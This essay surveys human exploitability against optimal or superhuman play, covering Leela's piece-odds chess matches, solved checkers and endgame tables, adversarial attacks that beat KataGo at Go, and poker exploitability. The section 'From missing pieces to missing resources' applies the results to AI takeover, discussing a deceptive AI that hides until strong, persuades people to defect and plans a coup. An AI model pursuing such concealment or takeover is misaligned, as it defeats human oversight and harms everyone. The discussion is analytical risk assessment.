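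The resulting style looks strange. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, which a player of its own strength would probably punish, and choosing pawn structures that few people have ever played. These choices are an attempt at a best response to people in general, rather than at minimax play.

### Match results

Komodo played most of the earlier matches. In January 2016 it beat Nakamura, then rated 2787, by 2.5 to 1.5. It drew the three games in which it was short of material. It started two of these without a pawn, and in the other it started without a rook and Nakamura without a knight. It won the fourth game, in which Nakamura had several free moves at the start. When Komodo started a full knight down in April 2020, it lost 5–1 to the semi-retired grandmaster David Smerdon, with 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, as Doggers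 reported in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*.

About three quarters of the predictions before that match had favoured the engine. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon recounts blundering away the extra knight in the first game. He then found a method, which was to exchange queens, even if it meant losing a pawn, and block the centre so that there were few tactics. Kaufman reports in *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid* that Komodo Dragon, a later version, beat Nakamura 6.5–1.5 at odds of two pawns. At knight odds, it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches with grandmasters.

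Leela's first big match, in March 2024, was also won by the human, David Navara, rated 2688. He prepared by playing through more than 250 games and wrote down five rules, including to keep the king safe, exchange queens and keep the position simple. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that he won 7–3, with six wins, two draws and two losses. Both losses came after he chose to play with less time. Leela was using contempt, but did not yet have a network trained for odds games.

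The new network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, as Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. It scored 83%, compared with Komodo Dragon's 33% in its three knight-odds matches. If the opponents had been equally strong, this would be a difference of about 400 Elo points. But they were different people and the samples are small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

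In December 2024 Leela played Awonder Liang, rated 2687, in a match to six wins. The time limit started at 10 minutes plus 5 seconds, and the players could change it during the match (Marcogio9, 2024, *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang*). Leela won 9.5–4.5, with six wins, one loss and seven draws. All six wins came in the ten games played at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. In the other four games, Liang won one and drew three.

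Longer games still favoured the human. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat the knight-odds bot 4.5–3.5 at a classical (slow) time limit, with two wins, one loss and five draws. Kaufman announced the result in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). A day later Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 to the same bot in blitz.

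Nakamura played three matches against the bots, the last of them in mid-2025. According to Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he drew at queen odds in bullet (about a minute each for the whole game), then lost two blitz matches, 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

Blitz results may depend more on how fast humans play than on how well they play, so slower games are more informative. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games from an event on 29 November 2025, in which Leela started without a rook against players rated from 1900 to 2463. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and competed for prize money at a club where the organisers could rule out cheating. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12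 games at once on one graphics card. Its performance rating was 2321, above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title. Many of the players were teenagers and probably stronger than their ratings.

Nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess using Stockfish, while some players lost with 90–92%. This is partly because Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces the estimated chance of winning, so a player who keeps a large lead to the end is bound to score high. Still, the losses seldom involved an obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated, gradually reduced its deficit, and took advantage when the human player overlooked something.

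In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could score above 50% over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that started without its queen, while the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, which were played with 3 minutes for the whole game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, with a total score of 20–14. The International Master Felix Xie came closest of the others, at 25–32, and several grandmasters did much worse. The bot had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds.

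### Break-even ratings and thinking time

Kaufman has estimated how strong a person must be to score 50% at each handicap. The blitz figure for queen-for-knight odds is the bot's performance rating in the 2026 challenge.

| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Human rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | About 2600 |
| Rook | Classical | About 2400 |
| Two knights | Classical | About 2000 |
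| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | About 2580 (FIDE blitz) |
| Queen | Blitz | Close to International Master |

The two-knight estimate is the least reliable. Leela's performance rating in the five Jerusalem games at those odds was only 1743, and Kaufman set his estimate higher because three of the games were against underrated children. For shuffled starting positions, or for classical games with half the time, Kaufman would add about 100 points to the rook and knight estimates.

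Thinking time matters about as much as a piece. At 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, the rook-odds bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. That is 588 points above its rating of 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference Kaufman rounds to 600. The comparison is rough because the blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, while those in Jerusalem averaged 2166. Leela also performs better against stronger players, partly because it often accepts an early draw by repetition when it is far behind, and stronger players are more likely to decline the draw and lose. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2417, which would reduce the difference to about 490.

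Extra time improves a person's results against the engine by hundreds of rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reported the same pattern at knight odds in early 2024, with the bot performing at about 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In bullet it won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none. People can work out most of the complications Leela creates if they have enough time, so its traps are much less effective in slower games.

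### Amateurs with a queen or more to spare

Weaker players can also beat a top engine if the handicap is big enough. The blogger titotal, who estimated their own strength at about 1100 on the FIDE scale, played Stockfish 14 at several handicaps and reported the results in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. With two extra bishops, the score was 2–2. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to get a win, and the games with an extra knight were hopeless.

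The drop from 50% to 2% looks surprising, because a rook is nominally worth only about a point less than two bishops. titotal's explanation is that a rook sits in the corner for much of the game, and by the time it could join in, Stockfish had usually won most of the material back. A handicap is also worth more to stronger players, since beginners lose pieces so often that one extra at the start hardly matters. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts a knight at around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is about International Master level, 600 when a 2400 player gives it to an 1800 player, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds.

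titotal's success at queen odds probably owed a lot to the opponent. The Leela team estimated that its early queen-odds bot performed at about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games. titotal's Lichess rapid rating was 1600, which predicts a score of about 24% against that bot, compared with 90% against Stockfish. The time limits may not have matched, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Later versions of the bot are far stronger.

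A larger set of amateur results comes from LeelaPieceOdds, a bot that offers handicaps from two knights up to a queen and both rooks. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on LessWrong, sorts its games by handicap, time limit and the person's rating. According to the post, the results probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder setting, while people who are losing keep trying. Many also play as fast as Leela even though they have more time, and some resign earlier than they normally would because the games are unrated.

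One commenter's account shows the effect of stopping. A player with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games at queen odds, slowly worked out how to win, and quit after about 70 games on reaching a score above 50%. The record therefore includes all the player's early losses but no games they might have won later. A single enthusiast can also distort the data. One person played more than a thousand games at the largest handicap, which produced a spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499. The post's author guesses that the biases inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

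Another commenter had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life. Against Leela without its bishops and knights, they played nine games in about 40 minutes, got one stalemate and finally won. They knew some standard advice, such as keeping pieces defended and exchanging when ahead. With only a queen and two rooks, Leela soon ran out of ways to create problems.

### How exploitable are the players?

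A player who starts a rook up should win every game with perfect play, so mistakes can lose a full point, rather than the half point at stake in level chess. The Jerusalem players scored 9 points from 31 games, or 0.29 per game, even with an hour and a half on the clock. Their average exploitability at rook odds was therefore at least 0.71 out of a possible 1.

Results against an ordinary engine can badly understate this quantity. titotal gave away only about 0.1 points per game to Stockfish at queen odds, but would probably have given away most of the point to Leela. Someone who saw only the Stockfish result might conclude that an amateur with an extra queen is fairly safe against any opponent.

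It is harder to say how much of Leela's success comes from knowledge of human mistakes in particular. Some of its habits would help anyone who is behind. Kaufman points out that being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4 against any opponent, so the side with less material should avoid even exchanges. He also says that the odds bots do clearly better than normal engines when the opponent is a traditional engine, though by a smaller margin than when the opponent is a network that imitates people. This suggests that Leela combines good general tactics for the weaker side with a learned model of human play. The model seems accurate, since in Kaufman's experience giving odds to a 2500-rated human is much like giving odds to a human-like network of the same strength.

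The model describes people in general, not the weaknesses an individual has shown in past games. A version that exploited those weaknesses could be more dangerous.

People can also learn how to play against the engine. Smerdon and Navara won by avoiding complications, and Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge before winning it. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, drew five blitz games against the rook-odds bot, for a score of 2.5–11.5. In some of them, Restrepo locked the pawns together and moved the king back and forth until the game was drawn. Nakamura got the same number of draws in as many games, although the draws were easier to get because Leela would repeat moves when behind.

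But practice doesn't always help. Blass found that one International Master, rated 2454, had lost 169 of his last 177 games against the knight-odds bot, most of them blitz, and won only two. He had beaten it before, knew how it played and had an extra knight in every game, but evidently that wasn't enough at three minutes a game.

### From missing pieces to missing resources

titotal ran the Stockfish experiment to test a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles likened humanity's position against a superintelligent AI to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster, who shouldn't expect to win whatever the details. titotal replies that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or Stockfish, with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an enormous lead in resources, and at some level of disadvantage no amount of intelligence is enough.

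The Leela results don't refute this reply, as the near-beginner's win shows, but they do show that the threshold is hard to locate. Most forecasters in 2020 thought that an engine could give a grandmaster a knight in rapid chess, and they were wrong. For decades, people were confident that masters would win slow games at rook odds, and that now looks wrong too. Chess players have centuries of experience with handicaps and a precise measure of skill. Nobody has anything comparable for a conflict between people and an AI, so there is little evidence for confident claims about how large a lead would keep people safe, or that no lead would.

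titotal lists several ways in which real conflict would favour the cleverer side more than chess does. It has secret information, far more possible strategies, new technology and the chance of persuading people to change sides. In chess a missing rook never comes back, but an AI that started with few resources could acquire more. A reader of titotal's essay adds that the scenario assumes people notice the threat in time. Chess players always know that the game has begun, whereas a deceptive AI would try to stay hidden until it was strong.

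Other differences favour people. Their starting lead could be far greater than a queen, since an AI would at first depend on them for electricity and hardware. They could also refuse to play by switching a system off or cutting its access, whereas a chess player who refuses to play loses the game. Finally, they could get help, possibly from another AI if they could trust it. The organisers in Jerusalem took care to prevent players from consulting an engine, because a person with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice should win almost every game. Leela's odds play is especially vulnerable to an opponent with a competent adviser because it relies on objectively bad moves.

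Leela also had unusually good conditions for learning. Its developers had an exact simulator of the game, networks that imitate human players closely, and hundreds of thousands of practice games for each version. The bots have since played more than a million games on Lichess, where a failed trick has no lasting consequences. An AI planning a coup would have no accurate simulator of governments and armies, and might get only one attempt. It would have read a great deal about how people behave, as another of titotal's readers argues, but that knowledge would be a poor substitute for repeated practice against them.

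The chess results are therefore a better guide to some real contests than to others. Fraudsters and sales systems deal with thousands of people in similar situations, quickly learn what works, and can hurry their targets. These conditions are close to the ones in which Leela does best. A government that has noticed a threat and can take a month to consult its own experts is in a much better position than a grandmaster with three minutes on the clock.

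## Checkers and chess endgames: human play against exact solutions

Nobody knows the result of perfect play from the opening position in chess, and estimates of a perfect player's strength depend on engines that make mistakes. Checkers and chess endgames with only a few pieces are small enough to solve exactly, so we can compare people's moves with perfect play.

### How to solve a game

Solving a game means working out the result when neither side makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position but no way of reaching it. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution also gives a strategy for reaching that result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result for every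 position that can arise.

An endgame table is a strong solution for positions with few pieces. A computer builds it backwards from the end of the game:

1. It lists every position with a given set of pieces, once with each side to move.
2. It marks a position as lost if the side to move is in checkmate.
3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
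4. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new to mark. All the remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to be computed first. King and queen against king has only about 40,000 positions. Seven-piece endgames have about 420 trillion, and volunteers finished a complete set of tables for them in 2018, after five months of computing. Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number by about 90. In February 2026 Lichess announced a partial eight-piece table, restricted to positions where a white and a black pawn block each other's path. According to Lichess's *Op1*, it covers 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games.

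### The proof that checkers is a draw

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a complete table. Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta instead built a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the table.

The forward search could skip nearly all lines of play. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program has to consider every move White might make, but it needs only one good reply to each. If each side has eight legal moves on every turn, the next six moves, three by each side, can be played in 8⁶ = 262,144 ways, but the proof has to follow only 8³ = 512 of them. The search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, and in 2007, 18 years after the project began, the team announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

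This is a weak solution. The program cannot lose from the starting position, but if its opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof does not necessarily show how to win.

The result did not surprise the top players, who had expected it for decades. The team used the best line of play in the human literature to guide the start of the search. They later compared the proof's main lines with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the human analysis. Experts evidently understood the opening of checkers very well. They also found the standard starting position boring, so tournaments choose the first three moves at random.

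### Marion Tinsley against Chinook

Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor, was the best checkers player on record. Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996) reports that Tinsley lost seven of the thousands of games he played in the last 45 years of his life, five to people and two to Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team had built to challenge him. *Checkers Is Solved* counts only three losses between 1950 and 1991.

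| Match | Tinsley's wins | Chinook's wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 1992 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| 1994 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Tinsley's win over Chinook in 1990 shows how good his judgement was. Just after Schaeffer, who was moving the pieces for Chinook, played its tenth move, Tinsley said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching 20 moves deep, and its search showed it ahead. Tinsley wrote afterwards that he had seen through to the end of the game and knew on the next move that he would win. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to detect that its tenth move was a mistake.

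In 1992 three of Tinsley's four wins came from Chinook's mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. By 1994 the program was much stronger, but Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws. He died of cancer the following April, so nobody found out which was better in 1994.

Checkers is a draw, so perfect play guarantees half a point per game, assuming that the randomly chosen openings are also draws. An opponent who beat Tinsley twice in 59 games and drew the rest would average 0.517 points per game. On this evidence, Tinsley's exploitability was at least about 0.02 out of a possible 0.50, compared with at least 0.49 for Magnus Carlsen in chess.

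The true figure for Tinsley was probably higher, because the 1992 version of Chinook was flawed and must have missed some chances. But the improved program did little better against Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player. In 70 match games in 1994 and 1995, Lafferty lost two, won one and drew 67.

Chinook later became unbeatable. In Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Schaeffer says nobody alive can win a game against the full program, though a person who played perfectly might draw. A machine can therefore be better than every human at a game even when the best humans have little room to improve. The dominance of chess engines implies large headroom above human play only because the engines win nearly every game.

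### What draws conceal

A record full of draws can make a player look closer to perfect than they are. All moves that preserve a draw are equally good in theory, but a player who keeps choosing the ones that are easy to answer will rarely win.

Chinook's programmers took advantage of this by changing the program so that when it determined a game was drawn, it looked for the draw that was hardest for the opponent to hold. In a 1994 test match against Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, Chinook won three games and drew nine. In each of the three wins, Chinook had reported that the position was a draw before Oldbury made a mistake.

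More serious mistakes can also go unnoticed. A move that turns a draw into a loss doesn't change the result if the opponent fails to punish it, and most of Tinsley's opponents were so afraid of him that they played only for a draw. Sometimes both players share a false belief. Discover shows a position that masters considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. The results of human games alone would probably not have exposed an error that everybody made.

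The draws also understate Tinsley's strength. Schaeffer reports that in old age Tinsley won only as many games as he needed and sometimes didn't bother to finish off winning positions.

### Human errors in chess endgames

With endgame tables, researchers can check individual moves as well as results. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, did this for chess positions with at most six pieces. They used about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million games from international tournaments. After excluding positions that were already lost for the player to move, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

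They count a move as a blunder if it worsens the result the player could have forced, by turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their main measure of difficulty is the "blunder potential", β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. In a won position, if 18 of the 20 legal moves are blunders, β is 0.9, and a player who moved at random would blunder 90% of the time.

A simple model fits the data fairly well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is

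β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these approximate blunder rates:

| Blunder potential | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

Tournament players are close to perfect in safe positions, but in the most dangerous ones they blunder about one time in twelve. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blunder more often at a β of 0.9 than online players rated 1200 do at 0.3. The two groups have separate rating systems, but the 2700-rated players are clearly stronger.

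Anderson and colleagues compared the effects of difficulty, skill and time by training a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder. Half of the test cases were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given only information about the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the information about the position did not improve the predictions.

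Skill still matters, because a small difference per move adds up, as it does in ordinary chess. If one player blunders on 3% of difficult moves and another on 1.5%, then over 30 such moves the first has a 60% chance of at least one blunder and the second 36%. The result also depends on the sample, in which blunder potential covered almost its whole possible range while most of the amateurs were rated between 1200 and 1800. The table above shows a sixfold difference between amateurs and tournament players at a β of 0.5, although some of that may come from slower time limits. When Anderson and colleagues held difficulty constant by looking at 25 common positions one at a time, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

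The finding about time is similarly limited, because the amateurs had only three minutes each for the whole game. Their blunder rate hardly changed once they had more than about ten seconds left, but we can't infer much from that about what they could have done with an hour. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position, presumably because those who didn't know what to do took longer.

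In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, even though the player to move had a forced win. Anderson and colleagues have no explanation. Perhaps the stronger players were following a rule of thumb that fails there.

### Queen against rook

In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen can force a win from almost any position. Chess players have known this since the 18th century, and they used to think it was fairly easy. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against Belle, a chess computer that defended with a complete table of the ending. The table showed that he could win the rook or give checkmate within 31 moves. The rules allowed him 50, but the game was a draw. *Mark Rubery Chess* recounts that Browne then prepared better and won a rematch, capturing the rook on the 50th move.

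Human defenders usually keep the rook next to the king, where the queen eventually traps it. Belle moved the rook far away whenever its table showed that this was safe, even though the rook looked easy to lose there. Against one standard defence, the winning method starts by moving the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. The grandmaster John Nunn thinks that even a strong player has to know this method beforehand. Browne's rematch suggests that people can learn the ending within weeks, and that part of the gap between human and perfect play was therefore missing knowledge. But in 2006 Alexander Morozevich, then one of the world's leading players, had the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko and only drew.

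Browne's first game also shows a gap in the measure Anderson and colleagues used. A player can move the queen back and forth without giving up the theoretical win. None of those moves counts as a blunder, but after 50 of them the game is a draw.

Some theoretical draws are just as hard to hold. In the ending of rook and bishop against rook, the weaker side can usually draw with perfect defence, but the English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it 27 times out of 27.

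Larger tables have revealed mistakes by some of the best players in history. Tigran Petrosian had a winning position against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976 but drew, and Michael Adams did the same against Hannes Stefánsson in 2023. In a game from the world championship match that began in 1984, Garry Kasparov had only one move that held the draw against Anatoly Karpov, and analysts took about 30 years to establish this. Lichess chose these games to showcase its tables, so we can't use them to estimate how often top players make mistakes.

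### Wins that nobody understands

The longest forced wins in the tables are far beyond human play. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists record wins of 262 moves to checkmate with six pieces and 549 with seven. With eight pieces, the physicist Marc Bourzutschky has found a win that takes 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture, promotion or checkmate. Most of the moves seem aimless. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through some of the earlier record wins, thought a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner.

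In one sense, these positions leave enormous room to improve on human play, since a person has practically no chance of finding hundreds of correct moves that nobody can explain. But the 50-move rule makes them draws in competitive chess, so *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes the 584-move win as strictly of theoretical interest. Queen against rook is better evidence of the limits of human play, because the win fits within that rule and a grandmaster still missed it.

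Tinsley came close to optimal play in checkers partly because a draw was enough, so he could repeatedly choose a second-best move without losing. He also had an exceptional memory for more than a century of published analysis. Browne had to make steady progress for dozens of moves against a defender that made no mistakes, and he could not have learned that defence from books. A single piece can completely change how close people come to perfect play. Any competent club player can win with a king and queen against a bare king, but even a grandmaster may fail if the defender also has a rook and plays perfectly from a table.

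## Go and poker: strong players with large hidden weaknesses

Belle revealed Walter Browne's trouble with queen against rook because it had a complete table of the ending. Most players never meet an opponent that can punish every mistake, so their results are a poor measure of their exploitability, which is how much they would lose to the strategy that does best against them. Researchers have built programs to look for such weaknesses in Go and poker, and have found large ones in players that beat nearly everyone.

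### How far Go engines are ahead of professionals

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, 4–1 in 2016. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat the version that had defeated Ke 89–11.

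*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's developers reported 5,185 for their program. As in chess, ratings that high come from games between programs, so the gap of nearly 1,300 points is very rough. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives a more cautious estimate of about 4,500 for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, when it examines 512 positions per move. That is some 650 points above the best human, who would score about 2% against it.

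Go players even out differences in strength with handicap stones, which the weaker side places before the game begins. Professionals need fewer than nine stones against the best engines. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional with nine would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### Professionals improved after 66 flat years

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go engine to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, move quality stayed about the same for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. The rise shows that professionals had not reached the limit of human ability, though 66 years without improvement could reasonably have suggested that they had.

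Other research supports the view that the engines caused the improvement. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* reports that Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied nearly 750,000 moves and found that professionals made better decisions when they followed strategies suggested by an AI program. The review *Computers and chess masters* puts the gain at about two percentage points less than two years after a free engine came out in 2017, with younger players gaining much more. It also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players in the army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

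Some of the gain must be memorized opening moves, as in chess. But Shin and colleagues also found that professionals played previously unseen moves more often, and that these moves became associated with better decisions. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones. Professionals had evidently been missing good ideas that they could use once an engine had shown them. The improvement is small compared with the engines' lead, so it is stronger evidence that a plateau is a poor guide to the human limit than evidence of where that limit is.

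### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo learned Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo:

1. The attacker starts with a random neural network and plays whole games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which does not learn from its losses.
2. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
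3. When it looks ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Since a random player would lose every game to the full program, the attacker begins with an early, weak version. When it wins more than half its games, it moves on to a stronger version, and later to versions that search further ahead.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the numbers inside it.

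The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring. In one game they analysed, the researchers thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the move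 that would have saved the stones.

Search makes KataGo harder to beat, but does not remove the weakness:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and let it search a billion instead. It still chose a losing move in all five.

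If the players alternate colours, perfect play in Go guarantees an average of at least 0.50 points per game. KataGo scored less than 0.03 when searching 4,096 positions per move, so its exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.50. By this measure, KataGo, which no person can beat in normal play, is almost as exploitable as Magnus Carlsen is at chess.

But the attacker is a bad Go player. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, which is beginner level. No set of Elo ratings can describe the resulting cycle, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, beginners beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

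People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would have made a professional practically unbeatable.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

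Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had the program play a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first) from positions with ring-shaped groups. The old attacker soon lost all 50 test games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

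Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo's training with it had more than doubled. They trained an attacker that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker used a new trick against the December 2023 version, getting KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

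The team also tried an arms race, which made attacks harder but did not stop them. For nine rounds they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, usually by a wide margin. But the last attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.

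Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different type of neural network. KataGo's network works out the state of the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move. Even when it searched twice as many, an attacker beat it in 78% of games.

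That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that practises only against itself seldom meets an opponent who plays badly in a strange way, so it may never learn to judge the resulting positions. Perhaps beginners see the danger because people learn from many different opponents. More varied training might fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues also suggest a program that keeps learning while someone attacks it, which none of their defended programs could do.

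### Measuring exploitability in poker

In Go, the attackers' results give only a lower limit on exploitability, but researchers can compute it exactly in heads-up limit Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, two players get two private cards each, share up to five face-up cards and bet fixed amounts over four rounds. Exploitability is usually measured in thousandths of a big blind (mbb). The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards, and the other player has to put in half as much. A player who folds, or gives up, at the start of every hand therefore loses an average of 750 mbb per hand.

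*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that plays this form of poker almost perfectly. The team first announced the result in 2015. Cepheus learned by playing against itself. For every action at every decision point, it kept a number called regret, which measures how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action. It then chose among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret. If raising had a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding 0, it raised 75% of the time and called 25%. Its method never let regret fall below zero. In earlier methods, an action that had done badly could build up a large negative regret, and the program would then ignore it for a long time even after it became useful.

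After 1,579 rounds of this, which took 200 computers more than two months, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could reliably detect a flaw that small by playing. An opponent who used the best possible counter-strategy and played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of one hand by about 5 big blinds, so it moves the average over all those hands by about 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb. The opponent would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

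Researchers could also go back and measure older programs, most of them from the University of Alberta's entries in an annual competition. The figures are losses in mbb per hand:

| Program | Against Cepheus | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |

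Polaris narrowly beat professionals in a 2008 match, yet a best response would have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost slightly less to Cepheus than the 2008 version but was far more exploitable. Nobody could have learned this from ordinary matches, because even over 100,000 hands, luck leaves an uncertainty of about 31 mbb in either direction, larger than any of the losses to Cepheus in the table.

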